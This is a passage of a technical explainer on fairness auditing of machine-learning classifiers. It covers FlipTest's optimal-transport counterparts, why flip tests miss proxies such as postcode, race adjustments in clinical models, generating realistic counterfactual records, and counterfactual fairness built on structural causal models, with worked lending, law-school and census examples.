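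If w is below 0.26, Dana is in the negative flipset, because the lender rejected her and approved Hugo. Omar isn't, because the lender also rejected Ed. If w is above 0.26, Omar is in the negative flipset and Dana isn't. The set has one member in both cases, which is no coincidence. Let B be the number of pairs in which both people are approved. Every other approved person in group 1 is in the positive flipset. Every other approved person in group 0 is the counterpart of someone in the negative flipset. So

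approved in group 1 = B + size of the positive flipset,
approved in group 0 = B + size of the negative flipset.

Subtracting one line from the other shows that the flipsets are the same size exactly when the model approves equally many people in each group, which means equal approval rates because the groups are the same size. Black and colleagues prove this for the exact optimal map, but the argument works for any one-to-one matching, even a random one. The choice of cost therefore changes who is in the flipsets and how large they both are, but not the difference between their sizes.

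An auditor should look at the size of each flipset as well as the difference between the two sizes. If an employer hires 1,000 women whose male counterparts it rejects, and rejects 1,000 women whose male counterparts it hires, the hiring rates are equal but 2,000 women got a different decision from their counterparts. The rejected women may have something in common, such as short hair. To find out, the auditor compares the distribution of each feature in their flipset with its distribution among all women.

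FlipTest also produces a "transparency report", which ranks the features by how much they differ between the members of a flipset and their counterparts. For each feature j it computes two averages over the flipset:

average of (x_j − counterpart's x_j) and average of sign(x_j − counterpart's x_j).

The first average measures the size of the difference. The second measures how consistent its direction is, and equals 1 or −1 if the direction is the same for everyone.

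### Replacing the exact map with a neural network

Computing the exact map takes too long for large groups, and the result gives no counterpart for a new applicant. Black and colleagues therefore approximate it with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator G takes a real member of one group and outputs a profile that should look like a member of the other. The discriminator D scores profiles, and its training pushes the score down for real members of the other group and up for generated ones. The generator's training minimises

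average of D(G(x)) + λ × average of c(x, G(x)).

The first part rewards profiles that look real, and the second keeps each profile close to the person it came from. Without the second part, the generator could turn a woman with no work experience into a man with twenty years of it, as long as the generated men looked right as a group. The weight λ sets the balance between the two parts. Among generators that reproduce the other group perfectly, the one with the lowest loss is the exact optimal map, but in practice no trained generator reproduces the group perfectly. The counterparts are also invented profiles, not real people.

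An exact map must send each person to someone in the sample, so a person's counterpart can change a lot when the auditor draws a new sample. Besides being faster, the network's approximation produced counterparts that varied much less in tests with samples of 500.

Black and colleagues tested how many flips come from noise alone by creating two groups that differed only in features the classifier couldn't use. They trained the classifier on random labels to make its decision boundary as irregular as possible. A perfect map with unlimited data would produce no flips, but the network produced 167 in one direction and 148 in the other among 10,000 people, or about 3% in total.

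### A biased police model and a seemingly fair employer

The Chicago Strategic Subject List contains arrest data that the city used to estimate who was likely to be involved in a shooting. Black and colleagues built a deliberately biased model from it. Their model uses only age and the number of narcotics arrests, which is correlated with race, and marks people as high risk if

−53 × age + 25 × narcotics arrests > 65,

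with both features rescaled to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. It marked 3,683 of 41,560 Black subjects as high risk. Of these, 1,290 had white counterparts whom it marked as low risk. Only 4 of the Black subjects marked as low risk had high-risk counterparts. The people in the larger flipset were younger than Black subjects overall and had more narcotics arrests, and narcotics arrests came top of the transparency report.

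These flips affect 3.1% of all Black subjects, about the same share as in the noise test. The evidence of bias is their direction, since noise produced nearly as many flips one way as the other.

The hiring experiment shows that similar group hiring rates can hide differences in how a model treats paired individuals. Zachary Lipton and colleagues had invented a population in which work experience and hair length both differ between men and women. A training method designed to equalise hiring rates then produced a model that rewards long hair, because hair length is a proxy for gender. In the FlipTest experiment, this model hired 30% of women and 27% of men. Of the 10,000 women, it rejected 715 whose male counterparts it hired, and it hired 1,215 whose male counterparts it rejected.

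The disadvantaged women had shorter hair and more work experience than the average woman, but much less experience than their male counterparts (by 1.3 standard deviations). The advantaged women had much longer hair than their counterparts (by 1.6 standard deviations) and slightly less experience. An employer could defend the rejections by pointing to experience, but would struggle to defend hiring people for their hair. Black and colleagues conclude that the model discriminates against some men.

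The transparency report cannot identify causes by itself. In another Chicago experiment, the biased model used age, narcotics arrests and two measures of having been a victim of violence. But the feature that differed most consistently was the trend in a person's recent criminal activity, which the model didn't use. Black and colleagues recommend following up with tools that change a model's inputs one at a time.

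### How accurate are the pairs?

An exact map would produce the same pairs whichever group the auditor started from. Black and colleagues check for this by training a second network in the opposite direction. The table shows their counts as shares of the group that each network starts from. "High scorers" are people whose actual score on the Chicago list was above the threshold.

| Test | Black subject or woman does worse: original map, reverse map | Black subject or woman does better: original map, reverse map |
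|---|---|---|
| Chicago, everyone | 3.1%, 4.9% | 0.01%, 0.02% |
| Chicago, high scorers only | 4.0%, 0% | 1.9%, about 30% |
| Hiring | 7.2%, 7.7% | 12.2%, 10.8% |

For hiring, the difference in size between the two flipsets should equal the gap in hiring rates, which was about 3 percentage points. The difference is 3 points under the reverse map and 5 under the original map, so the network's errors are large enough to matter when the flipsets are nearly equal in size.

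For the high scorers, the two maps contradict each other. Black and colleagues attribute this to the small number of white high scorers, only about 630. These white subjects were also all quite young, while the 5,335 Black high scorers varied more in age, and the city's score depended heavily on age. Because a map has to reproduce the white group's ages, it gave some older Black subjects young white counterparts. The model marked these counterparts as high risk because they were young, which made the older Black subjects look favoured.

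Categorical features can also produce odd pairs. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals*, point out that in the census income data about 62% of men but only 14% of women are married, while 12% of men and 41% of women are separated. A separated woman's counterpart is therefore more likely to be a married man than a separated man. Categories such as jobs also have no natural distance between them. To address this, the paper replaces each category with a list of probabilities predicted from the person's other features, and transports the list. The results depend on how good the predictions are.

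FlipTest compares optimal transport with the causal model of Kusner and colleagues on law school data, using a classifier that predicted whether a student would finish in the top half of the class. The classifier predicted success for none of the 1,008 Black applicants, so the positive flipset was empty under both methods, and the negative flipset contained every applicant whose counterpart was predicted to succeed. It had 835 members with transport and 811 with the causal model's counterfactuals. These similar totals show only that the two methods generated successful counterparts at similar rates, 83% and 80%. They are weak evidence that the methods would agree about individuals under a less extreme classifier.

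De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport with a squared Euclidean cost gives the same counterparts as certain causal models, including common linear ones. If the real causes work differently, the transport counterparts can differ from the causal ones, and the data alone may not show this.

### Same number of arrests or same rank?

FairTest, an earlier program by Tramèr and colleagues, uses a decision tree to look for subgroups in which the model's output is strongly correlated with the sensitive attribute. It defines the subgroups by their features, so it compares people with similar numbers of arrests, whereas FlipTest compares people with similar positions in their own groups.

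Black and colleagues illustrate the difference with invented data in which prior arrests are the only feature. People in group A average three arrests, and people in group B average one. The model labels people with no arrests low risk and people with two or more high risk, and decides at random for those with one. FairTest found a correlation between group and risk in the whole population, but it shrank in every subgroup examined because the model treats people with the same number of arrests alike.

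FlipTest found that the model marked 2,572 of the 10,000 people in group A as high risk but their counterparts in group B as low risk. It found no pairs where the reverse was true. Everyone in this flipset had more arrests than their counterpart, by 1.44 on average. Someone with two to four arrests in group A has the same rank as someone with one arrest in group B.

The right comparison depends on whether arrests are good evidence of risk. If they are, FairTest's comparison is fairer, and FlipTest flags a difference that the model may legitimately use. If police arrest members of group A more often for the same behaviour, comparing people with equal numbers of arrests treats the biased counts as accurate. Similarly, pairing Dana with Hugo, who earns 8 more, treats the income gap between the groups as something that a fair comparison should remove. A lender would object that it is supposed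 to consider income.

Some later methods let the auditor choose which features to hold equal. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) uses transport distances to measure how much a model's outputs differ between groups among people with the same value of a chosen feature. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) also compares groups at the same value of a feature, as FairTest does, but without transport. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea to repair a model. It ranks students by predicted grade among members of the same group with the same estimated ability. It then gives students with the same rank and estimated ability the same grade, averaged across groups. The method relies on being able to recover ability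 from the students' records.

### Matchings hidden inside fair models

*Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever a model's scores have the same distribution in two groups, the groups can be matched so that both members of every pair get the same score. For groups of equal size, an auditor can find such a matching by ranking each group by score and pairing people of equal rank. If the paired people have very different features, the model has achieved equal rates by treating dissimilar people alike. Between two models that are equally accurate and equally fair to the groups, the paper recommends the one whose pairs have more similar features.

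It also proposes a version of the flipset that needs no threshold. For a chosen map T, it averages the gap between each person's score and the counterpart's:

average of |f(x, s) − f(T(x), s′)|,

where s and s′ are the two groups. Training a model to keep this number small guarantees similar average scores, whatever the map. A badly chosen map can still produce an unreasonable model, while a low-cost one helps to keep scores similar within subsets such as people over 60.

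### One feature at a time

An ordinary transport map changes all features together, which makes it hard to explain why a particular person got a particular counterpart. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, change the features one at a time, in an order set by an assumed causal graph. Each feature takes the value at the same rank in the other group, among people who share the values already assigned to its causes.

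In an invented example, a person in group 0 has a score of 18.2%. Sequential transport gives their counterpart in group 1 a score of 61.4% if the first feature influences the second, and 56.3% if the influence runs the other way. Ordinary transport, which uses no causal diagram, gives 56.5%. The choice of method mattered less on the law school data, where sequential and ordinary transport gave almost the same average change in the predictions for Black students.

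The step-by-step method also shows where the difference comes from. When the first feature influences the second, the 43-point rise breaks down as follows:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Group only | −10.7 points |
| First feature | +15.6 points |
| Second feature | +38.2 points |

A flip test would stop after the first row and report that belonging to group 1 lowers this person's score.

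## What do flip tests miss when other features are correlated with the sensitive attribute?

An auditor who stopped after that first row would get the wrong sign, because the changes to the other two features far outweigh the drop. A flip test doesn't change the features in a person's file that are correlated with the sensitive attribute. This can hide unfair treatment or make a fair correction look like discrimination.

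### Why a model that never receives the attribute always passes

Write an input as (u, a), where a is the sensitive attribute and u is everything else in the file. If the model doesn't take a as an input, its output is some function g of u alone, so

f(u, 1) = g(u),
f(u, 0) = g(u).

The two outputs are equal for every u, and no input can flip, whatever g does and whomever it harms.

Rule 2 is a model of this kind. It gives Dana a score of 28 whether her file puts her in group 1 or group 0. But among applicants who earn 32, it approves those in postcode 0 and rejects those in postcode 1. If each group's postcode shares are the same at every income, Rule 2 approves 90% of these applicants in group 0 and 10% in group 1. A verifier would still correctly prove that Rule 2 has no discriminatory instances.

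A lender could deliberately discriminate through a feature correlated with race and still pass a flip test. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that estimates risk from the applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history, so that it can refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas. The bank's scores can still be calibrated, meaning that minority and other applicants with the same estimated risk default at the same rate.

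Conversely, if a model passes the flip test on every possible input, its developer could delete the attribute without changing any decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this requirement anti-classification. It is close to "fairness through unawareness", which *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) criticises because proxies for the attribute remain.

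A complete flip test checks whether a model behaves as if it had never received the attribute. In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) doubt that this is the right goal. They reviewed how researchers use explanations to look for bias in language software and found that the usual check is whether a model relies on words explicitly tied to a protected attribute, such as gendered pronouns. They argue that such checks lead at best to "colourblind" models, which may receive the information but ignore it. They suspect that these models have much the same problems as models that never receive it.

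The same argument applies to loan data, especially when developers retrain a model on the discriminatory instances they have found. Retraining penalises the model for using group but still rewards it for matching past decisions. A model that had learned Rule 1 could meet both objectives fairly well by moving towards Rule 2.

### When using the attribute corrects a distortion

Suppose an admissions test understates the ability of everyone in group 1 by 5 points. A college knows this, so it adds 5 points to their scores and then admits anyone with at least 60.

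| Person | Group | Test score | Corrected score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 1 | 57 | 62 | Admitted |
| Flipped input | 0 | 57 | 57 | Rejected |
| Equally able person in group 0 | 0 | 62 | 62 | Admitted |

A flip test compares the first two rows and counts a discriminatory instance. But the person in the second row is less able than the applicant, because a score of 57 means an ability of 57 in group 0 and 62 in group 1. The first and third rows describe equally able people, and the college admits both. If the college dropped the correction, it would pass every flip test, but applicants from group 1 would need an ability of 65 to get in, while those from group 0 would need 60.

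Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, work out the general condition for a model to use a proxy openly in order to cancel the proxy's hidden influence on another feature. The same algebra fits the college. Let the test score be X = N + βa, where N is ability and β is the distortion, and let the decision depend on λX + μa. Substituting for X gives

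λX + μa = λN + (λβ + μ)a.

Group membership has no net effect only if μ = −λβ. With β = −5 and λ = 1, μ must be 5, which is the college's correction. If the test is distorted and the college uses it, a rule of this form can treat equally able people alike only by using group membership directly.

Medical data contain distortions of this kind. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied predictions of colorectal cancer for 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants had higher cancer rates but were less likely to report a family history and more likely not to know it, which suggests that their records were less complete. Among participants of the same age, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by 74% for white participants but made no measurable difference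 for Black participants.

A model without race had to give family history the same weight for everyone, and it underestimated the risk for Black participants. When Zink and colleagues added race, Black participants rose from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk. Doctors would be more likely to screen people in this half. Accuracy improved only slightly, and Zink and colleagues think other causes, such as unequal access to screening, also contributed to the difference in risk.

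The new model fails the flip test badly. For a person with no known family history, changing the recorded race from white to Black multiplies the predicted odds by 1.38.

In criminal justice, Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that when a man and a woman have comparable criminal histories, the woman usually poses less risk of violence, so a gender-neutral score can overstate her risk. Wisconsin therefore uses separate tools for women and men. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) recommends checking whether risk estimates are accurate for each group, and reports that adding group membership to the model can typically correct inaccurate ones. It also acknowledges that the public may not accept such models even where they are legal.

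Adjustments can also do harm. A formula for kidney function raised the estimates for Black patients by about 16%, on the conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes how this made their kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnosis and access to transplants. A flip test would flag both the kidney formula and the cancer model. To tell them apart, an auditor needs evidence about the patients' actual health, just as the college needs evidence that the distortion is 5 points and not 2.

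### Flipped inputs that describe hardly anyone

Changing only the sex of a "husband" in the census income data produces a female husband, and a model's prediction may change because of that odd combination rather than because of sex. *FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Black male cleaner who works 80 hours a week. Changing his sex to female moved the model's prediction from high income to low, but also changing "husband" to "wife" returned it to high.

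The researchers checked 100 random test cases by hand, adjusting whichever related features seemed to need it. The plain flip test wrongly flagged 20.4% of the cases that were fair after adjustment and missed 27.5% of those that were unfair. These percentages fit 10 of 49 fair cases and 14 of 51 unfair ones, so the plain test was wrong in roughly a quarter of all cases. These error rates depend on the researchers' own judgement of what a natural counterpart would look like, which served as the benchmark.

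A model's decisions about kinds of people who hardly exist are weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. Suppose everyone in group 1 lived in postcode 1 and everyone in group 0 in postcode 0. Rule 1 and Rule 2 would then make the same decision about every real applicant. But Rule 1 would fail the flip test and Rule 2 would pass, because the rules disagree only about people whose group and postcode don't match. The lender's records couldn't be used to tell the rules apart, so a trained model's behaviour on those inputs would depend on details of the training method. Black and colleagues give this as a reason for querying a model only on inputs that resemble real data.

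The search programs make the problem worse because they also change ordinary features. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) warns of unrealistic instances, such as a loan to a 10-year-old. The paper scores sets of generated discriminatory instances for "naturalness", where 100% means that the values of each feature and the relationships between pairs of features perfectly match those in the real data. On neural networks, the symbolic execution search averaged 49%, Aequitas 58%, and ADF and NeuronFair 69%. The scores describe whole sets, so a score of 69% doesn't mean that 31% of the instances are impossible.

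Latent Imitator introduces a program of the same name that tries to search only among plausible people. The program first trains a generative network to turn random lists of numbers into realistic records. It generates a million records, runs the model under test on each, and uses the most confident decisions to fit a flat boundary between the lists that lead to a yes and those that lead to a no. It then moves each list onto this boundary in one step and tests the resulting record, along with one from each side of it. The generator makes all these records resemble the data, so their naturalness stays at 80% to 83%.

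Unrealistic inputs can exaggerate discrimination, but Xiao and colleagues' figures show that they can also understate it. The table gives the percentage of inputs that flipped in their neural networks and the percentage of real records that still flipped after they retrained the networks on discriminatory instances from two programs.

| Data and attribute | Random inputs | Real records | Real records, retrained with NeuronFair | Real records, retrained with Latent Imitator |
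|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, race | 7.1% | 16.3% | 13.1% | 8.6% |
| Census income, age | 10.7% | 26.9% | 25.5% | 17.3% |
| Bank marketing, age | 25.8% | 27.9% | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Medical spending, gender | 7.8% | 11.7% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

In the census data, real records flipped more than twice as often as random inputs. In every comparison, retraining on the more realistic instances also reduced flips among real records more than retraining on the less realistic ones.

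A simpler way to avoid absurd inputs is to specify constraints on the data. The tool in *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021) accepts these before it generates tests, so a user could require borrowers to be adults.

But a realistic starting record can still have an unrealistic twin, because Latent Imitator creates the twin by changing only the sensitive attribute. Xiao and colleagues justify this by reporting that protected attributes are not significantly correlated with the others, citing an average correlation of 0.09 between attributes in the census data. An average over many pairs can hide a strong correlation, such as the one between sex and being a husband.

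### Changing the related features too

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) acknowledges that flips can create "imaginary" people, and uses rules of thumb to prevent the most obvious cases, such as a married woman who is listed as a husband. Writing such rules for every dataset would be slow, so in *TabChange*, Dahal and Kacker (2026) have a program learn from the data which features to adjust.

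The program starts by measuring the mutual information between the sensitive attribute A and each other feature B,

I(A; B) = sum over values a and b of P(a, b) × log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

Mutual information is zero if two variables are independent. If no feature's mutual information with the sensitive attribute exceeds 0.1, the program flips only that attribute. Dana's lender has two equally large groups, with 90% of one and 10% of the other in postcode 1. The mutual information between group and postcode is about 0.37, so the program would adjust her other features too.

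To do so, it trains one network to compress each record into a short list of numbers and another to rebuild the record from that list and the sensitive attribute. It also trains a third network to predict the attribute from the list, while training the first to make those predictions fail. Once the list no longer reveals the attribute, the program can rebuild the record with a different value of the attribute, and features linked to it should change to match. Dana's rebuilt record would probably have postcode 0, where Rule 2 approves her, so this version of the test would catch the rule that every plain flip test misses.

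Dahal and Kacker count a changed record as natural if it fits patterns that an algorithm found in the data. In a synthetic dataset with very strong links between features, nearly all flips that changed only the sensitive attribute broke these patterns. In the COMPAS criminal records, where the links are weak, almost none did. When their program flipped sex in the census data and also adjusted other features, 99.8% of the changed records fit the patterns.

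In the German credit data, sex and age have low mutual information with every other feature, so the program used plain flips, but only 45% of the results for sex and 43% for age kept to the patterns. Several weak links may combine into a strong one, which measuring one pair of features at a time would miss. Or many of the real records may already break the patterns, since the dataset has only 1,000 people. Checking the unchanged records against the same patterns would help to separate these explanations.

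People find the task hard as well. Yu and colleagues gave 17 students a man's record with the sex changed to female, and asked them to alter up to seven features so that the favourable prediction became unfavourable. Nine succeeded. In 12 reviews of these nine records, fellow students always called the record realistic, but in six they said the new person was too different from the original. The students also disagreed about the rules, such as whether someone who is separated can still count as a husband or wife. Most of them tried changing the person's race to Black, which mixes a test for racial discrimination into one for sex discrimination.

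### Who decides what is a proxy?

These difficulties are one reason to flip only the sensitive attribute. If the decision changes after a plain flip, the model must have used that attribute. If an auditor had also changed four other features, any of the five could be responsible. A plain flip therefore isolates direct use of the attribute, which is roughly what lawyers call direct discrimination.

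Some correlated features are legitimate grounds for a decision. Kilbertus and colleagues cite the well-known dispute over admissions at Berkeley, which admitted a lower share of women than of men, mainly because women applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, women had a slightly higher admission rate. A test that changed the department along with the applicant's sex would have wrongly attributed the effect of applicants' own choices to the admissions decisions. A critic might still ask why the departments that women preferred were so hard to get into, but that is a different complaint from saying that admissions staff rejected women because of their sex.

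Kilbertus and colleagues call a feature such as department choice a resolving variable, meaning that the attribute influences it "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". They describe two starting points for deciding which features to change. A sceptic treats every influence of the attribute on the decision as suspect unless it passes through a feature that someone has justified. A benevolent auditor accepts every influence unless it passes through a feature that someone has labelled a proxy. If nobody has said anything about postcodes, the sceptic would object to Rule 2 and the benevolent auditor wouldn't. The starting point therefore determines whether the lender has to justify using postcode or Dana has to argue that it is a proxy.

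Statistics alone can't determine whether a model's use of a correlated feature is wrong. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys the competing definitions and concludes that the term covers a cluster of related concerns, with no single clear definition. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) takes two elements from Tschantz's framework: proxy capacity, which is roughly whether a feature can stand in for the attribute, and proxy use, which is roughly whether the model relies on it in that way. Data and queries can provide evidence of both, but neither makes the use wrong. Income, for example, may have proxy capacity, yet lenders routinely use it. The program in *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) finds and removes proxy uses from models, but leaves the decision about which ones are inappropriate to a "normative judgment oracle", which in practice is a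 person or an institution.

The August 2026 hiring audit, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, depends on the auditor's judgement of which features are proxies and which are "merit" features. The program neutralises the proxies by giving them the values of the privileged group.

The main experiment used census data in place of job applications, and a prediction of high income counted as advancing to the next round. The listed proxies were sex, race and a flag for people aged 40 or over, which are the sensitive attributes themselves. Education, working hours and type of employer counted as merit. Despite its name, the experiment was therefore a flip test on three attributes at once, and it did not neutralise correlated features such as postcode.

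The model advanced women at 0.078 times the rate of men. Reversing every decision that flipped raised the ratio to 0.449, below the 0.80 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. The paper attributes the remaining gap to merit features correlated with sex, such as education and hours.

Even that improvement in the ratio came mainly from turning people away, and few rejected women gained anything. The test flagged 8.0% of all decisions, but only 0.9% of the total were rejections that would have become approvals. The other 7.1% must have been approvals that would have become rejections. The model originally advanced 12.8% of people, and reversing every flagged decision would reduce that to about 6.6%. The paper sensibly recommends sending flagged cases to a human reviewer instead of reversing them automatically.

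The same paper also tests the method on the COMPAS data, treating race as the only protected attribute and age as a merit feature. The change may be defensible, because age discrimination law applies to hiring and not to predictions of reoffending. But the data did not require it, and another auditor could have classified the features differently and got different results.

Auditors can make this choice visible by running the test with different lists of features that change along with the group. Dana's rejection under Rule 2 passes if every other feature stays fixed, but fails if postcode is on the list, and the lender then has to justify the penalty. Adding income to the list is harder because someone has to work out what Dana would have earned in group 0, whereas postcode has only one other value to try.

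## Can a causal model say how the other features would have changed?

To work out what Dana would have earned in group 0, someone has to state how group affects income. A structural causal model does this for every feature. It has three parts. The observed variables V include group, income and postcode. The background variables U stand for everything the model leaves out. The equations F compute each observed variable from its causes. A diagram called the causal graph summarises the model, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

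For Dana's lender, suppose that group doesn't affect income and that postcode follows the equation

z = 1 if v < 0.1 + 0.8a, and z = 0 otherwise.

Here v is a background number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The equation puts 10% of group 0 and 90% of group 1 in postcode 1, as in the lender's records. It also implies that changing a person's group would move the threshold but not v, a claim the records don't contain.

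Dana belongs to group 1 and lives in postcode 1, so her v is below 0.9. In group 0 she would live in postcode 1 only if her v is below 0.1, which has a probability of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. She would live in postcode 0, where Rule 2 approves an income of 32, with a probability of 8/9.

### Abduction, action and prediction

This calculation has three steps. In abduction, the analyst uses the person's file to infer the background variables. In action, the analyst sets the sensitive attribute to another value. In prediction, the analyst uses the equations to recompute everything that depends on it. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, every other value a′ and every outcome y,

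P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides start from the same real file, but the left keeps the person's attribute and the right changes it to a′. For Dana and the outcome "approved", Rule 2 gives 0 on the left and 8/9 on the right, so the rule isn't counterfactually fair.

Álvarez and Ruggieri apply the same steps to records of 21,790 law school applicants. Their fitted equations are

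grades = 3.21 − 0.22R + 0.13G + e₁,
test score = 37.8 − 4.64R − 0.61G + e₂,

where R is 1 for non-white applicants, G is 1 for women, and e₁ and e₂ are the background variables. An imaginary school adds 0.6 times the grades to 0.4 times the test score and admits people who score above 20.8, roughly the standard of a top law school. It uses neither race nor gender.

For a non-white man with grades of 3.60 and a test score of 43, abduction gives e₁ = 3.60 − 2.99 = 0.61 and e₂ = 43 − 33.16 = 9.84. The analyst then sets R to 0 and recomputes.

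| | Actual applicant | Counterpart with R = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 3.60 | 3.82 |
| Test score | 43 | 47.64 |
| Weighted score | 19.36 | 21.35 |
| Decision | Rejected | Admitted |

Because the equations only add and subtract fixed amounts, every non-white applicant's weighted score rises by the same 1.99 points. The counterpart would therefore get in exactly when the applicant scored above 18.81. For women, removing the effect of gender adds only 0.17 points.

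The equations are clearly an approximation, since they give a non-white applicant who scored 44 a white counterpart who scored 48.64 on a test with a maximum of 48. The −4.64 also comes from an ordinary regression, so it is roughly the average gap between non-white and white applicants of the same gender. The model attributes the whole gap to race, but some of it could reflect who chose to apply. Silva agrees that such selection effects are a serious problem for causal models of fairness.

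### Building a predictor that passes

The simplest way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to use only features that the sensitive attribute doesn't affect, either directly or through other features. In the law school data, Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex affect both grades and test scores, so no features are left to use. They therefore try two models with stronger assumptions. In the first, a hidden variable, "knowledge", influences grades, test scores and first-year results, and the program infers it for each student. In the second, the program predicts first-year results from e₁ and e₂, the parts of grades and test scores that race and sex don't explain.

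The typical error in predicting first-year results was 0.873 with every feature and 0.894 without race and sex. It rose to 0.918 for predictions from the background terms and 0.929 for predictions from inferred knowledge. This loss of accuracy is modest, and Kusner and colleagues measure it against first-year results that they consider biased.

Like the college that corrected a distorted test, a counterfactually fair predictor may have to use the sensitive attribute openly. In the red car example, let the preference for red cars be X = αA + βU and the accident rate be Y = γU, where A is race and U is aggressive driving. An insurer who predicts accidents from car colour alone charges one race more, because race affects colour. If the insurer fits a regression on both colour and race, the prediction is

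(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU.

Only aggressive driving is left. This predictor fails the flip test. Rule 2 passes it but fails counterfactual fairness under the model above, so a predictor can pass either test and fail the other.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, work out the most accurate predictor that satisfies the definition. They assume that the background variables are independent of the attribute and that each person has exactly one counterpart. The best fair prediction is then the average of the best predictions for the person and the counterpart, weighted by the sizes of their groups. If the groups are equally large and the predictions are 0.6 and 0.8, both people get 0.7. For squared error, the unavoidable cost is

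variance of A × average of (expected outcome with A = a − expected outcome with A = a′)²,

where both expected outcomes are for the same background variables. With a gap of 0.2 for everyone and equal groups, the cost is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. Fairness of this kind costs most where the attribute makes the largest difference to the real outcome.

Those are also the cases in which it may not help the applicant. Silva considers a business owner whose customers are prejudiced. A counterfactually fair score may get the owner a loan, but the owner may still default because the prejudice remains. Silva proposes sharing the borrower's risk, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks.

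Silva also replies to Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, who imagine a law school applicant who has done well despite a severe disability, and argue that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat this exceptional person as average. Silva points out that a predictor can use a person's scores in both the actual and counterfactual worlds. In the law school equations, a non-white man who scored 43 would have scored 47.64 if he were white, and a white man who scored 43 would have scored 38.36 if he were non-white. The non-white man therefore has the higher score whether both men are white or both are non-white, and any predictor that increases with both scores ranks him first.

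### Adjusting the comparator

A causal model can also help an auditor who has only past decisions. Álvarez and Ruggieri define the all-else-equal comparator of a person i as a real or invented person j from another group with

d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε,

where d is a distance that ignores the sensitive attribute and ε is a small tolerance. For the adjusted comparator, the auditor first uses a model g to remove the effects of the attribute from i's features:

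d(g(xᵢ, aᵢ), xⱼ) ≤ ε.

In their tenure example, Clara and Mike each have 12 papers and Vincent has 18. If d is the difference in papers, Mike is at distance 0 from Clara. If g adds six papers to Clara's count for the time she lost to motherhood, Vincent is at distance 0 and Mike is at distance 6. The two definitions agree when the attribute has no effect on the other features. Álvarez and Ruggieri suggest that this is roughly true of orchestra auditions behind a screen, because the quality of playing should not depend on gender. A CV is different because it lists details such as the applicant's high school, which may be linked to race.

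Their experiment compares ordinary situation testing with a causal version called counterfactual situation testing. Both methods compare rejection rates among an applicant's k nearest neighbours in each group, and in this experiment they flag a non-white applicant if the rate is at all higher among the non-white neighbours. The causal version looks for white neighbours who resemble the applicant's generated counterpart instead of the real applicant.

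| Attribute and method | k = 25 | k = 50 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, situation testing | 40 | 61 | 108 |
| Race, causal version | 296 | 337 | 605 |
| Gender, situation testing | 117 | 229 | 492 |
| Gender, causal version | 106 | 253 | 605 |

At k = 50, the causal version flags 9.6% of non-white applicants (337) and situation testing flags 1.7% (61). The paper describes this as almost a tripling, but the ratio is about 5.5. For gender, the two methods nearly agree, as one would expect given its small effects in the equations.

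Ordinary situation testing flags some applicants even though the school applies one cutoff to everybody and never sees race. With exact matches, the rejection rates would always be equal. But non-white applicants make up only 16% of the data and score lower on average. The 50 non-white applicants most similar to someone near the cutoff probably cover a wider range of scores than the 50 most similar white applicants and include more people below the cutoff. One extra rejection is enough for a flag. The number of flagged applicants also grows with k, which fits this explanation, because a larger search has to include less similar people.

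The 61 flags are therefore better read as background noise than as signs that the school treated equal applicants unequally. The causal version uses the same kind of neighbourhoods, so it presumably has some noise too. Its additional flags come from comparing non-white applicants with white applicants who have higher scores. Assuming the equations are right, these flags indicate how many people the school might have treated differently if race had not affected their scores. The school could still argue that it needs to select on test scores. An auditor who can run the school's rule doesn't need neighbours and can apply the rule directly to each counterpart.

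### Contrasting two people's decisions

Dana could also ask whether it was fair to reject her and approve Ben. *Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chakraborti, Patra and Noble, 2019) extends counterfactual fairness to such questions. It distinguishes contrasts between two possible decisions about one person, between the decisions about two people, and between decisions about one person at different times. Its example is an employer whose software assigns one employee to London and another, who also wanted London, to a satellite office.

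For two people, they require that:

- the decision process is counterfactually fair to each of them;
- the software gives each person's actual decision a higher probability than the alternative;
- this ordering survives when a causal model gives both people the same sensitive attribute.

If both employees wanted London, the employer should also show that the successful one's probability of getting it was higher by at least some minimum margin, whichever attributes the two are given.

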